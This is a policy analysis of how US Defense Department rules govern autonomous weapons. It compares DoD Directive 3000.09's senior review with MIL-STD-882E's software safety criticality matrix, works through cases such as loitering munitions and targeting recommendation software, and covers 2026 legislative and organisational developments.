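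Some of that language would tighten the rules for a learned function. The test in the 2023 directive is whether AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a program that specifies only desert conditions needs to show only that its classifier works in the desert. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Under that definition, the program would also have to find out what the classifier does over farmland. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so the revised directive or the program would have to.

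Section 2 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would arguably stop a contractor from quietly installing a retrained classifier. But a program office could presumably give the approval, so the requirement wouldn't settle whether the retrained version has to go back to the senior officials.

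A separate provision gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. This was a month after the deadline for revising the directive, so anyone revising it on time would have had to finish before the methods were complete.

The yearly review is much more frequent than the department's general rule requires. Horowitz explained in 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel every directive within ten years, and he gave that rule as the reason for the 2023 text. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI would be outdated within six months. A yearly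 review could catch problems such as the undefined point at which a modified weapon needs new approval. But a weapon that takes four years to develop could then face different rules at its second review than at its first.

Experts disagree about how worrying the order is. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields.

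### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, was less confident. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked for answers to six questions within two weeks:

1. How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or through targets that AI decision aids recommend?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory, bases and airspace?
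3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in, or passing through, their territory, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on such weapons, have staff for this?

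The second and third questions rest on the argument that an enemy could fool a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in the country that hosts US forces, and that the host might then withdraw its permission for bases or flights. The enemy would gain more from this political reaction than from the strike. The letter offers no example, but the argument gives commanders a military reason to care about testing, in addition to the humanitarian one.

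Gallego didn't ask how many weapons had gone through the senior review or whether anyone had received a waiver, so even a full answer might not have disclosed either. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, though his deadline had not yet passed. No public answer has turned up since.

In a statement to NOTUS, a Defense Department official repeated the assurance about critical operational decisions and added that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This repeats a common misreading, since the directive does not require a human in the loop. The statement may be accurate about how troops use today's weapons. If so, they are going beyond what the directive requires, and the department could relax the practice without changing the directive.

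### Putting the review into law

Because the senior review exists only as department policy, the department can change or abolish it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June, and the draft would write the existing process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

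The repository could be especially useful for learned functions. If a munition locks onto a combine harvester before an operator stops it, the near miss reveals a weakness in the classifier that testers may not have thought to check. The draft assigns much of the performance checking to the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have trouble doing the work well.

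The House committee's version would instead order another revision of the directive, this time to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." Nguyen suggests that Congress wait for the revised weapons rules and then write them into law. That would keep the law current, but if the revision weakened the review, Congress would make the weaker version permanent.

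The November 2026 elections may help the Senate approach, because the committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won the Senate, and according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the US military. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, and report directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes their memorandum of 30 November, which sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee for commander and a date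 of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations.

None of this has publicly changed who signs the senior review. For now, it mainly affects earlier decisions. The National Law Review explains that West's office recommends where to invest, shapes the services' priorities and is trying a new way to buy weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The military departments appear to keep most of the money and still run the programs. The office can therefore influence which autonomous weapons reach the reviewers and how soon, although it has no vote in their review. Hegseth's counter-drone guidance has a similar aim. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is meant to reform lengthy approval processes for weapons used against drones.

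The command's eventual powers matter more. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", roughly the power to develop and buy its own equipment. If it bought weapons, it would need the duties that the 2023 directive gives to the services and other buyers, such as software system safety. A revised directive would be the natural place to assign them.

The Senate committee's bill proposes a similar command with its own operational test authority. If the bill became law, much of the evidence before the senior officials could come from the organisation whose purpose is to field the weapons. There is precedent for this, since the services also test what they buy, but it would make an independent test office more important.

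It is uncertain how much of this needs Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review argues that the president can create one under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, and that only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The November memorandum states that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", but doesn't specify which ones.

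### Whether a revised directive has appeared

The deadline of 3 September passed without a public update. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no revised directive, and the latest version found was the Department of Defense text of 25 January 2023. Some aggregator websites claim that an update has come out, but they offer no evidence and are not a reliable source for this claim.

The department may simply be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. Even if the revision was unpublished, Section 251 would require the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days. The memorandum also called for a separate classified annex by the same September deadline, but nothing public indicates that the annex deals with the review. Missing the deadline has no obvious legal consequence, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. The memorandum also didn't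 suspend the existing directive, so unless the department has replaced the 2023 text without announcing it, autonomous weapons still need both approvals, subject to the same exemptions and waiver.

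## How MIL-STD-882E sets the rigor of software work

MIL-STD-882E already has a procedure for deciding how much analysis and testing a piece of software needs, so the safety track can proceed without a new directive. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, described the procedure in four steps a few months after the standard was released. Engineers start with a hazard and its risk. They then decide how much control the software has over that hazard. This control and the severity of the possible mishap determine an index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. Finally, the engineers check whether the developers did that work and reassess the risk accordingly.

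### Severity and probability

The standard has four severity categories. A hazard needs to meet only one of the thresholds in a row to belong there.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant but reversible |
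| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

MIL-STD-882E assigns a hazard to its highest severity category, catastrophic, whether it could kill one person or a hundred. Almost any hazard that involves a lethal munition hitting the wrong target therefore falls in that category. Since these hazards differ little in severity, differences in the required software work come mostly from how much control the software has.

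For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability to determine the risk level. The Department of Defense gives example ranges for each probability level in a non-binding appendix to the standard, and programs must document whatever numbers they use. If there are no data, engineers use verbal descriptions, such as "likely to occur often in the life of an item". The table shows the example ranges and the risk level for each combination.

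| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
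| E. Improbable | Under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated | Can no longer occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose a munition's fuze sets off the warhead too early, close enough to kill its own crew, once in 5,000 launches. The hazard is catastrophic because it can kill the crew, and remote because its probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the risk is serious. The designers then add a separate safety device that fails once in 1,000 times the crew needs it. If the two parts fail independently, the probability of the accident drops to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The hazard is now improbable and the risk is medium, the lowest level a catastrophic hazard can reach unless the designers eliminate it.

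The risk level also depends on the unit the program uses to measure how often a hazard occurs. The appendix allows rates per firing, per flight hour, per mile driven or per year of service, among others. A catastrophic hazard that occurs once in 500 launches is occasional, and the risk is high. If each flight lasts four hours, the same hazard occurs once in 2,000 flight hours, which makes it remote and the risk serious. A less senior official may then be able to accept the risk for the same weapon.

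### Why software has no failure probability

Software is specific to its application, and it doesn't wear out the way a fuze does. A flaw in a program is in every copy from the first day, but it does harm only when an input triggers it. A program could therefore run safely on a thousand flights over desert and still have a flaw that only farmland would trigger.

A classifier is a partial exception, because testers can measure how often it mislabels a set of pictures. But that error rate applies only to scenes like those in the pictures. The software tables in MIL-STD-882E make no separate provision for measured error rates and use five software control categories in place of probability.

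### The five software control categories

1. **Autonomous.** The software controls potentially safety-significant hardware, and there is no possibility of "predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity" to prevent the mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a problem and intervene. This category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately, in a predetermined way, to control a hazard.
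3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues commands, but a control entity has to complete them, and there are redundant, independent safeguards for each defined hazardous condition. This category also covers software that generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, if several such safeguards exist.
4. **Influential.** The software generates safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap.
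5. **No safety impact.** The software doesn't control safety-significant hardware, and it doesn't provide or carry safety-significant information.

The standard's 2012 text doesn't define "control entity", but the context suggests it means a person or another system. The first two category names are easy to confuse with the directive's terms. The directive classifies whole weapons by who selects the target, while the standard's categories apply to individual software functions and depend on whether anything can stop a mistake.

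### From category to index to required work

The next table, the standard's software safety criticality matrix, gives the software criticality index for each combination of control category and severity category.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
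| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing for that function. It also sets a default risk level that applies if nobody specifies or completes that work.

| Index | Required work | Default risk if the work is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
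| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the function as not safety-related | None |

An index of 1 means that a mistake in the software could do great harm with little to stop it, so the developers have to examine the software more closely. It doesn't mean that the software is dangerous or that the design is unacceptable.

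The table gives only one line to each level and doesn't specify how deep an analysis of the design must go. An appendix suggests optional tasks, such as independent code reviews, tests with out-of-range inputs, and repeat tests after changes. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly argues that the standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a car industry safety standard.

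If the work is missing or incomplete, the program manager can either pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official with the proper authority can accept the default risk. A program can therefore field index 1 software without analysing its code, as long as the right official accepts a high risk. The standard treats missing evidence as a risk in itself, even if the software later turns out to work perfectly.

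Finishing the required software work doesn't automatically make the risk low, because the work may uncover defects. The appendix gives example criteria for rating a defect by how many safeguards still stand between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap. One such safeguard is an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. The risk is high if no independent interlock remains, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain.

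### A classifier with and without an interlock

For example, a loitering munition's image classifier might choose the target and start the dive. The hazard is that it classifies a civilian truck as military. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. No person or other system can detect the mistake and stop the attack, so the control category is 1. Together, these ratings give an index of 1, which means the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If they don't finish this work, the default risk is high.

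Now suppose the designers add an independent interlock. A separate computer with its own heat sensor has enough time to break off the dive, and does so unless the object has the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle. The control category changes from 1 to 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard is still 1, so the required work and the default risk stay the same.

The software would move to category 3 only if an operator or another system had to complete the attack command, and if redundant, independent safeguards covered each defined hazardous condition. The index would then be 2, and the developers could skip the code analysis.

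| Arrangement | Control category | Index | Required analysis (all need in-depth testing) | Default risk | Example rating for a known dangerous defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High | High |
| One independent interlock | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High | Serious |
| Command needs completing, with redundant safeguards | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious | Medium, if two safeguards remain |

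The interlock can lower the rating of a defect that the developers find, but they must still look for defects. This seems sensible when a mistake could kill someone, since a single safeguard can fail too. If the worst outcome were critical rather than catastrophic, the same interlock would change the index from 1 to 2, which requires less rigor.

The interlock also requires its own safety work. The Department of Defense counts hardware or software as a safety-critical item if it may mitigate a catastrophic or critical hazard. If the interlock's heat sensor relies on software, engineers also have to classify that software, which might contain a second learned function.

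### What the joint guidance adds

Smith traces the standard's software rules to two older documents, a 2008 NATO publication on munitions software and the Pentagon's 2010 *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) cites a current department instruction that requires a program's lead systems engineer to apply the method in MIL-STD-882E, with the handbook as guidance on software risk.

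Programs can use the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) to turn the standard and the handbook into concrete tasks. The guide divides the work into 13 tasks, from the government's first safety plan to support after fielding. It first came out in 2016, and a review by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute led to changes in the part on code analysis in the 2018 revision.

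Its most useful addition is a detailed method for reaching the index. Engineers list everything the system does, including functions that the specification leaves out but the hardware makes possible. For each function they consider four kinds of failure, which might look like this for the munition's classifier:

- The function doesn't happen. The classifier gives no label, and the munition flies on.
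- It malfunctions. The classifier labels a civilian truck as a military one.
- It happens out of sequence. The classifier picks a target before the munition has checked that it is inside its permitted area.
- It happens too early or too late. The label arrives after the object has moved and another vehicle has taken its place.

Engineers rate the severity of each consequence and give the function the worst rating. For the index, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities use the unmitigated severity, meaning the harm that would follow if no safeguard worked. An interlock that would probably catch the classifier's failure can therefore affect only the control category, so a contractor can't use it to justify rating the failure as marginal.

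The engineers then map each safety-significant function to the parts of the software that carry it out, so that developers know which code needs which level of rigor. The guide also says the contractor's safety plan should include a table of specific tasks for each index, and provides a starting table that a program can tailor to its size and complexity. Budgets and schedules may influence this tailoring, but according to the guide, that will probably increase safety risk. At the end, a developer should be able to explain how it met the required level of rigor and where the evidence is.

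The functional analysis, Task 208, is optional, so all this depends on whether the contract requires it. The guide recommends ordering it along with several other tasks. Without it, a program must still assign an index but may have a much weaker record of why it chose that index.

### Arguing the category down

The control category rests on judgment, and developers have a reason to argue for a less demanding one. Suppose the classifier only proposes a target, and an operator has six seconds and a small picture in which to approve the attack. At least four classifications are arguable:

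| Argument | Control category | Index for a catastrophic hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Six seconds is too short for the operator to catch a mistake, so nothing can intervene | 1 | 1 |
| The operator has enough time to detect a mistake and stop the attack | 2 | 1 |
| The operator completes the command, and redundant safeguards exist | 3 | 2 |
| The classifier only provides information, and doing nothing is safe because no attack happens without approval | 4 | 3 |

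Developers must analyse the design and the code under the first argument but not under the last, and the default risk falls from high to medium. The software and the operator's screen are the same in every case.

The standard's definitions weaken the last argument. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the definitions reserve for marginal or negligible consequences. Information that could lead to a death is safety-critical, which points to category 3 or higher. But the matrix also has a cell for category 4 software with catastrophic severity, which would have no use if the definition applied strictly. A contractor could fairly cite that cell as evidence that category 4 is meant to be broader than the definition implies.

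Reviewers can also argue for a stricter category. The standard's notes associate category 1 with complex software that has "interacting parallel processors", and category 2 with moderately complex software that has no parallel processing or few interfaces. Image classifiers often run on chips that do many calculations in parallel, so a strict reviewer could cite these notes to keep a classifier in category 1.

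It is more important to check whether the safeguards are independent. The probability that a classifier and an interlock both fail is the probability that the classifier fails multiplied by the probability that the interlock fails when the classifier has. Suppose each makes a dangerous mistake on 1 percent of objects. If the mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong about one object in 10,000. If both use the same camera and the same objects fool them, both are wrong about one in 100, and the interlock adds nothing. The same applies to an operator who sees only the classifier's label and a box around the object.

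The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities address this by asking for hazard analysis detailed enough to show "sufficient AND-Gate protection". The analysis must show that an accident requires several separate failures and trace each one to its cause. For the interlock above, a reviewer would want to know whether the heat sensor shares power, processing or data with the camera.

The guide also spreads the decision among several people. The government customer must approve the contractor's safety plan, including the table of tasks. Any change to the control category definitions needs a justification and approval from the proper government authority. A system safety working group must approve any tailoring of the tasks, and the guide strongly recommends that outside safety reviewers agree to it. The standard's appendix adds that a tailored matrix should require at least as much work as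 the original.

Some of those reviewers are the services' own software specialists. *Developing a Software System for the Department of War* (Mutuel, 2026) lists an August 2026 training session on what developers should expect from the Technical Review Panel of the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, with presenters from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Experienced reviewers can probably spot an implausible category, but they still have to decide whether six seconds is enough, and the standard gives no number for comparison.

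### The current edition and its successor

Change 1, the September 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E, is still current. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as active and most current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement from May 2026, still cites MIL-STD-882E.

Change 1 mainly concerns harm to civilians. A Pentagon action plan had called for the standard to cover features such as an adjustable warhead yield and a way to abort an attack after launch. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the change defined civilian harm and listed requirements for reducing it among the examples of what programs should identify. The revised passages that Hales quotes don't mention an abort feature, although such a feature could help determine whether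 a classifier belongs in category 1 or 2. Hales lists no changes to the software tables.

The new definition of civilian harm is also broader than the standard's definition of a mishap. It includes civilian casualties from military operations in general, while a mishap must be unintentional. A classifier that mistakes a family's truck for a military one can cause a mishap. If commanders knowingly accept civilian deaths in an attack on the right target, those deaths count as civilian harm but probably not as a mishap.

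The joint working group on the standard has been considering a replacement since 2021. Federal agencies must use outside standards when that is lawful and practical, so the group identified 31 candidates. Only one, from SAE International, seemed viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022. Among other problems, the SAE standard had no mandatory risk matrix and didn't require approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

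DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts then looked for weaknesses in the standard itself and found 62 gaps. If the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments and then decide what should go into an 882G. No public draft of 882F has turned up, and it is unclear whether the council has approved a revision. OUSD(R&E)'s *System Safety Engineering*, an undated web page from the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, lists updating the standard as the working group's task.

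That page also says the growth in autonomous systems, AI and complex software makes it "imperative to further develop and optimize" system safety engineering, but it doesn't explain what should change. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has a place in the working group, so AI may well be among the 62 gaps, but DeLuca and Vega don't list the gaps.

Meanwhile, some of the services' safety offices are working on the problem. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents initiatives by the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, including one to certify the safety of AI-enabled systems and one to collect and curate the data to support that certification. This work could shape how one command applies the standard, but it doesn't amend the tables, so a learned classifier still gets the same index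 as hand-written software with the same control over the same hazard.

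## What counts as autonomous, and which weapons each track catches

DoD Directive 3000.09 applies the terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" to whole weapons, while MIL-STD-882E applies them to individual software functions.

| | Directive 3000.09 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | A weapon system | A software function |
| Autonomous | Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | The software controls hardware that could cause harm, and no planned, safe intervention can prevent the mishap |
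| Semi-autonomous | The weapon is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | The software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| What follows from "autonomous" | Senior review, unless an exemption applies | The strictest software control category, which combines with severity to set the required work |

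A weapon's label under DoD Directive 3000.09 often differs from its software's label under MIL-STD-882E. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous under the directive. But if nobody can call the missile back, nothing can stop its guidance software from steering it into the wrong aircraft, so that software is autonomous under the standard. A loitering munition might pick its own target, then circle for 30 seconds while a separate computer checks the choice and can cancel the attack. That weapon is autonomous under the directive, but its targeting software is only semi-autonomous under the standard.

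If a contractor tells a program office that its targeting software is "semi-autonomous," the office still doesn't know whether the weapon needs senior review.

### Capability and intent

The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. The first depends on what a weapon can do, and the second on what it is intended to do. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose users always choose them, fits both. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons settles most such cases by intent, because it applies as long as the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

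Intent is a useful test because almost any homing missile can hit something its operator didn't choose, so a test based only on capability could send most guided weapons to the senior officials. But the directive does not specify whose intent counts. Just Security reports that Anduril marketed the Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", though its operators reportedly approve each attack. If the software still has that supervised autonomous mode, the maker arguably intended it even though the military did not.

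A weapon's actual use can also differ from its declared intended use. The Turkish company STM says a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's precision strikes. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described possible autonomous Kargu-2 attacks on convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link to an operator. STM disputes that the drone was autonomous. The directive requires combatant commanders to use each American weapon in keeping with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. This rule is sensible, but it relies on commanders to keep a weapon within a category decided years earlier.

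Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. The directive counts these "lock-on-after-launch" weapons as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets the operator selected. Their classification therefore depends on how troops fire them as well as on their design.

It is also a matter of degree. Suppose objects the seeker would mistake for its target are scattered at random, averaging one per 50 square kilometres. The probability that an area of A square kilometres contains at least one of them is 1 − e^(−A/50). This is about 1 percent for a seeker that views half a square kilometre and about 63 percent for one that searches 50 square kilometres. The directive gives no figure at which such a missile stops being semi-autonomous.

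### Six cases

The next table applies both sets of rules to six systems. It assumes that a mishap could kill someone, which makes the severity catastrophic.

| System | Class under the directive | Senior review? | Software control category | Software criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuze controller | None of its own; it belongs to a munition | Not because of the fuze | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Supervised close-in defence gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it meets the conditions of a defensive exemption | 1 or 2 | 1 |
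| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Autonomous | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Homing munition locked on by an operator | Semi-autonomous | No | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Targeting recommendation software | Outside the directive, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No | 2 or 3, though a contractor might argue for 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Unarmed supply robot | Outside the directive | No | 1 or 2 | 1 |

Only the loitering munition needs senior review, but five of the six systems get the strictest index.

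A fuze controller determines when a warhead explodes, not what it hits. The directive doesn't apply to a fuze controller in an unguided shell. Under the standard, the controller's software criticality index is 1 with or without an independent safety device, because a fuze that goes off early can kill the crew firing the weapon.

The Phalanx close-in gun could count as operator-supervised even if its operator cannot react in time to prevent a mishap. The directive requires that an operator be able to stop the gun "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so it fires 150 rounds if the operator takes two seconds to react. If the target is a friendly helicopter, the operator may stop the gun too late to save it but in time to save a second one. A safety reviewer could reasonably put the gun's software in category 1 because nobody had time to prevent the first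 loss.

The loitering munition falls under both tracks. No exemption fits an offensive weapon that uses lethal force, and nothing can correct its choice of target. Under the directive, the need for review doesn't depend on how hard the target is to recognise. Just Security notes that from the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and that it was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A new American version would need the same review as a munition that uses a camera to look for trucks, although a radar signal is probably much easier to identify.

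The homing munition needs no senior review because an operator chose its target. Its seeker could still drift from a military truck to a bus, so the standard puts the seeker's software in category 1 unless something can abort the flight. If the operator steers the munition manually throughout its flight, for example by wire, the standard still applies but the directive doesn't.

Recommendation software ranks possible targets and passes the list to a person. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover software that just advises a headquarters. It allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to cue potential targets to operators. Neither case needs senior review.

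MIL-STD-882E has no such exclusion, and its definition of software includes commercial off-the-shelf products. The right control category for recommendation software depends on what the software is connected to. The standard advises programs to reassess the category of older software when it becomes part of a system of systems, a set of separate systems that work together. For example, a map display built for reading intelligence reports may need a stricter category once it sends coordinates to a launcher. This is only advice, though, and Task 209, the analysis designed for such combinations, applies only if the contract requires it.

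The supply robot is unarmed, so the directive excludes it. Its driving software still poses a catastrophic hazard because the robot could run over a soldier. The Department of Defense has a separate safety guide for uncrewed systems and their safety-significant software, written for safety engineers, program managers, designers and testers. The robot may therefore undergo extensive safety work without needing a senior official's approval.

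### Whether a mistaken attack counts as a mishap

The table's ratings for targeting functions assume that killing the wrong people is a mishap. MIL-STD-882E does not state this outright. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, and its definition of a hazard refers to an "unplanned event". But in a mistaken attack, the motor and warhead may work perfectly, and someone intended the weapon to destroy something. A program office might therefore treat the attack as a targeting error, not a safety problem, and leave the deaths out of its severity rating. The classifier could then get an index that indicates low criticality, because the remaining hazards would mostly involve the fuze and the motor.

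The text of MIL-STD-882E better supports the view that a mistaken attack is a mishap, because "unintentional" describes the death, not the launch. The standard also requires hazard identification to consider effects on the public, personnel and equipment. The Defense Department's accident-reporting instruction, as quoted in a U.S. Air Force safety glossary, defines mishaps to include injuries that the department's activities cause to people outside it.

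The directive also supports reading MIL-STD-882E as covering unintended engagements, because it ties system safety under the standard to their potential consequences. It also has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee standards for safety certification, "with particular attention to the risk of unintended engagements". DeLuca and Vega, from that under secretary's office, list these provisions among the policies that support reducing civilian harm.

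Friendly fire is easier to classify. Friendly troops are the department's own personnel, and the loss of their equipment also counts towards severity. An air-defence launcher shooting down a friendly aircraft is a mishap on almost any reading.

The case is harder when a person approves the attack, because a contractor could call the deaths a human error in targeting. Suppose an operator trusts a "tank" label and approves a strike on what is really a truck. The operator did intend to destroy that object, but the misleading label still seems to be a hazard under MIL-STD-882E. The standard requires engineers to look for hazards in the interfaces between people and the system, and its foreword describes managing risk through engineering "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations".

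Civilian deaths that a commander knowingly accepts probably aren't a mishap, but a strike that causes them can still be one if it also kills people unintentionally. For example, a commander might expect a strike to kill two bystanders, but the munition drifts and kills ten. The eight additional deaths make the strike a mishap. The definition also includes harm from planned events, but only harm to the environment. A planned strike that pollutes a river can therefore be a mishap even if the civilian deaths the commander expected don't make it one.

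A weapon can also cause deaths by not firing. If a ship's defence gun fails to fire at an incoming missile and the crew die, there was no unintended engagement, because the gun used no force. The standard does count a function as safety-critical if its failure to operate directly results in a mishap. But a mishap involves unintentional harm, and it is unclear whether these deaths qualify, because an enemy intended them.

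Change 1, the 2023 amendment to the standard, did not settle these questions. The changes that Hales lists don't include the definition of a mishap, and the new definition of civilian harm doesn't cover friendly troops. Hales traces the amendment to an objective in the Pentagon's civilian harm plan about understanding the civilian environment. The plan had a separate objective on reducing target misidentification. A program can remove the doubt by stating in its safety plan that it treats every unintended engagement as a mishap.

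### What each trigger misses

The directive's trigger is whether a weapon selects and engages targets by itself. A program office can often determine this from a short description of the concept, before anyone has written code or estimated the risk of an accident, and people outside the program can check the answer fairly easily. The trigger also raises the question of whether the department wants a machine to make this choice at all, which no hazard rating addresses. The senior officials can refuse a weapon, while a software criticality index only determines how much work its developers must do.

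But a weapon's class doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. An unsupervised drone that catches other drones in a net would need three signatures at each stage, because a net presumably counts as kinetic force and so no exemption applies. A homing missile that could sink a ship with its whole crew needs no signatures, as long as an operator chose the ship. The classification also gives designers an incentive to avoid the senior review by adding a button for operator consent.

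MIL-STD-882E's trigger is assessed severity and control, which is far more general than the directive's. An NDIA conference briefing on the standard's definitions describes its scope as including occupational health, hazardous materials, weapons, software and combat systems. The safety process applies without anyone first having to decide whether a program is AI or part of a weapon.

This approach is weak because it depends on someone thinking of the hazard. In Smith's account, every later step of the software process depends on first identifying one. Engineers working on a loitering munition will surely list "attacks the wrong object", but they may not think of a combine harvester as a wrong object, and the test pictures may then not include any. The standard's instruction to use accident records and lessons from similar systems is good advice for a fuze, but there may be few records for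 a new classifier.

The index also doesn't show which lethal systems deserve the most attention. The fuze controller and the munition that picks its own target both get an index of 1. That is reasonable as a measure of how much software work they need, since either could kill people. But the index doesn't reflect that only the munition picks its own target, which is the difference that led the Pentagon to write the directive.

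The two triggers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Senior officials may ask about a hazard that engineers missed, and a weapon that avoids senior review still has to go through the safety process. Recommendation software is more likely to be missed by both. It is outside the class that needs senior review. Its developers could also easily overlook the hazard, because any deaths would come later, from a weapon that another program built.

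### Two proposals for the revised directive

CSIS wants the revised directive to cover software that directs weapons. Its proposed definition applies to "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. CSIS argues that the present definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike is therefore selecting the target, even if a simple drone delivers the explosive.

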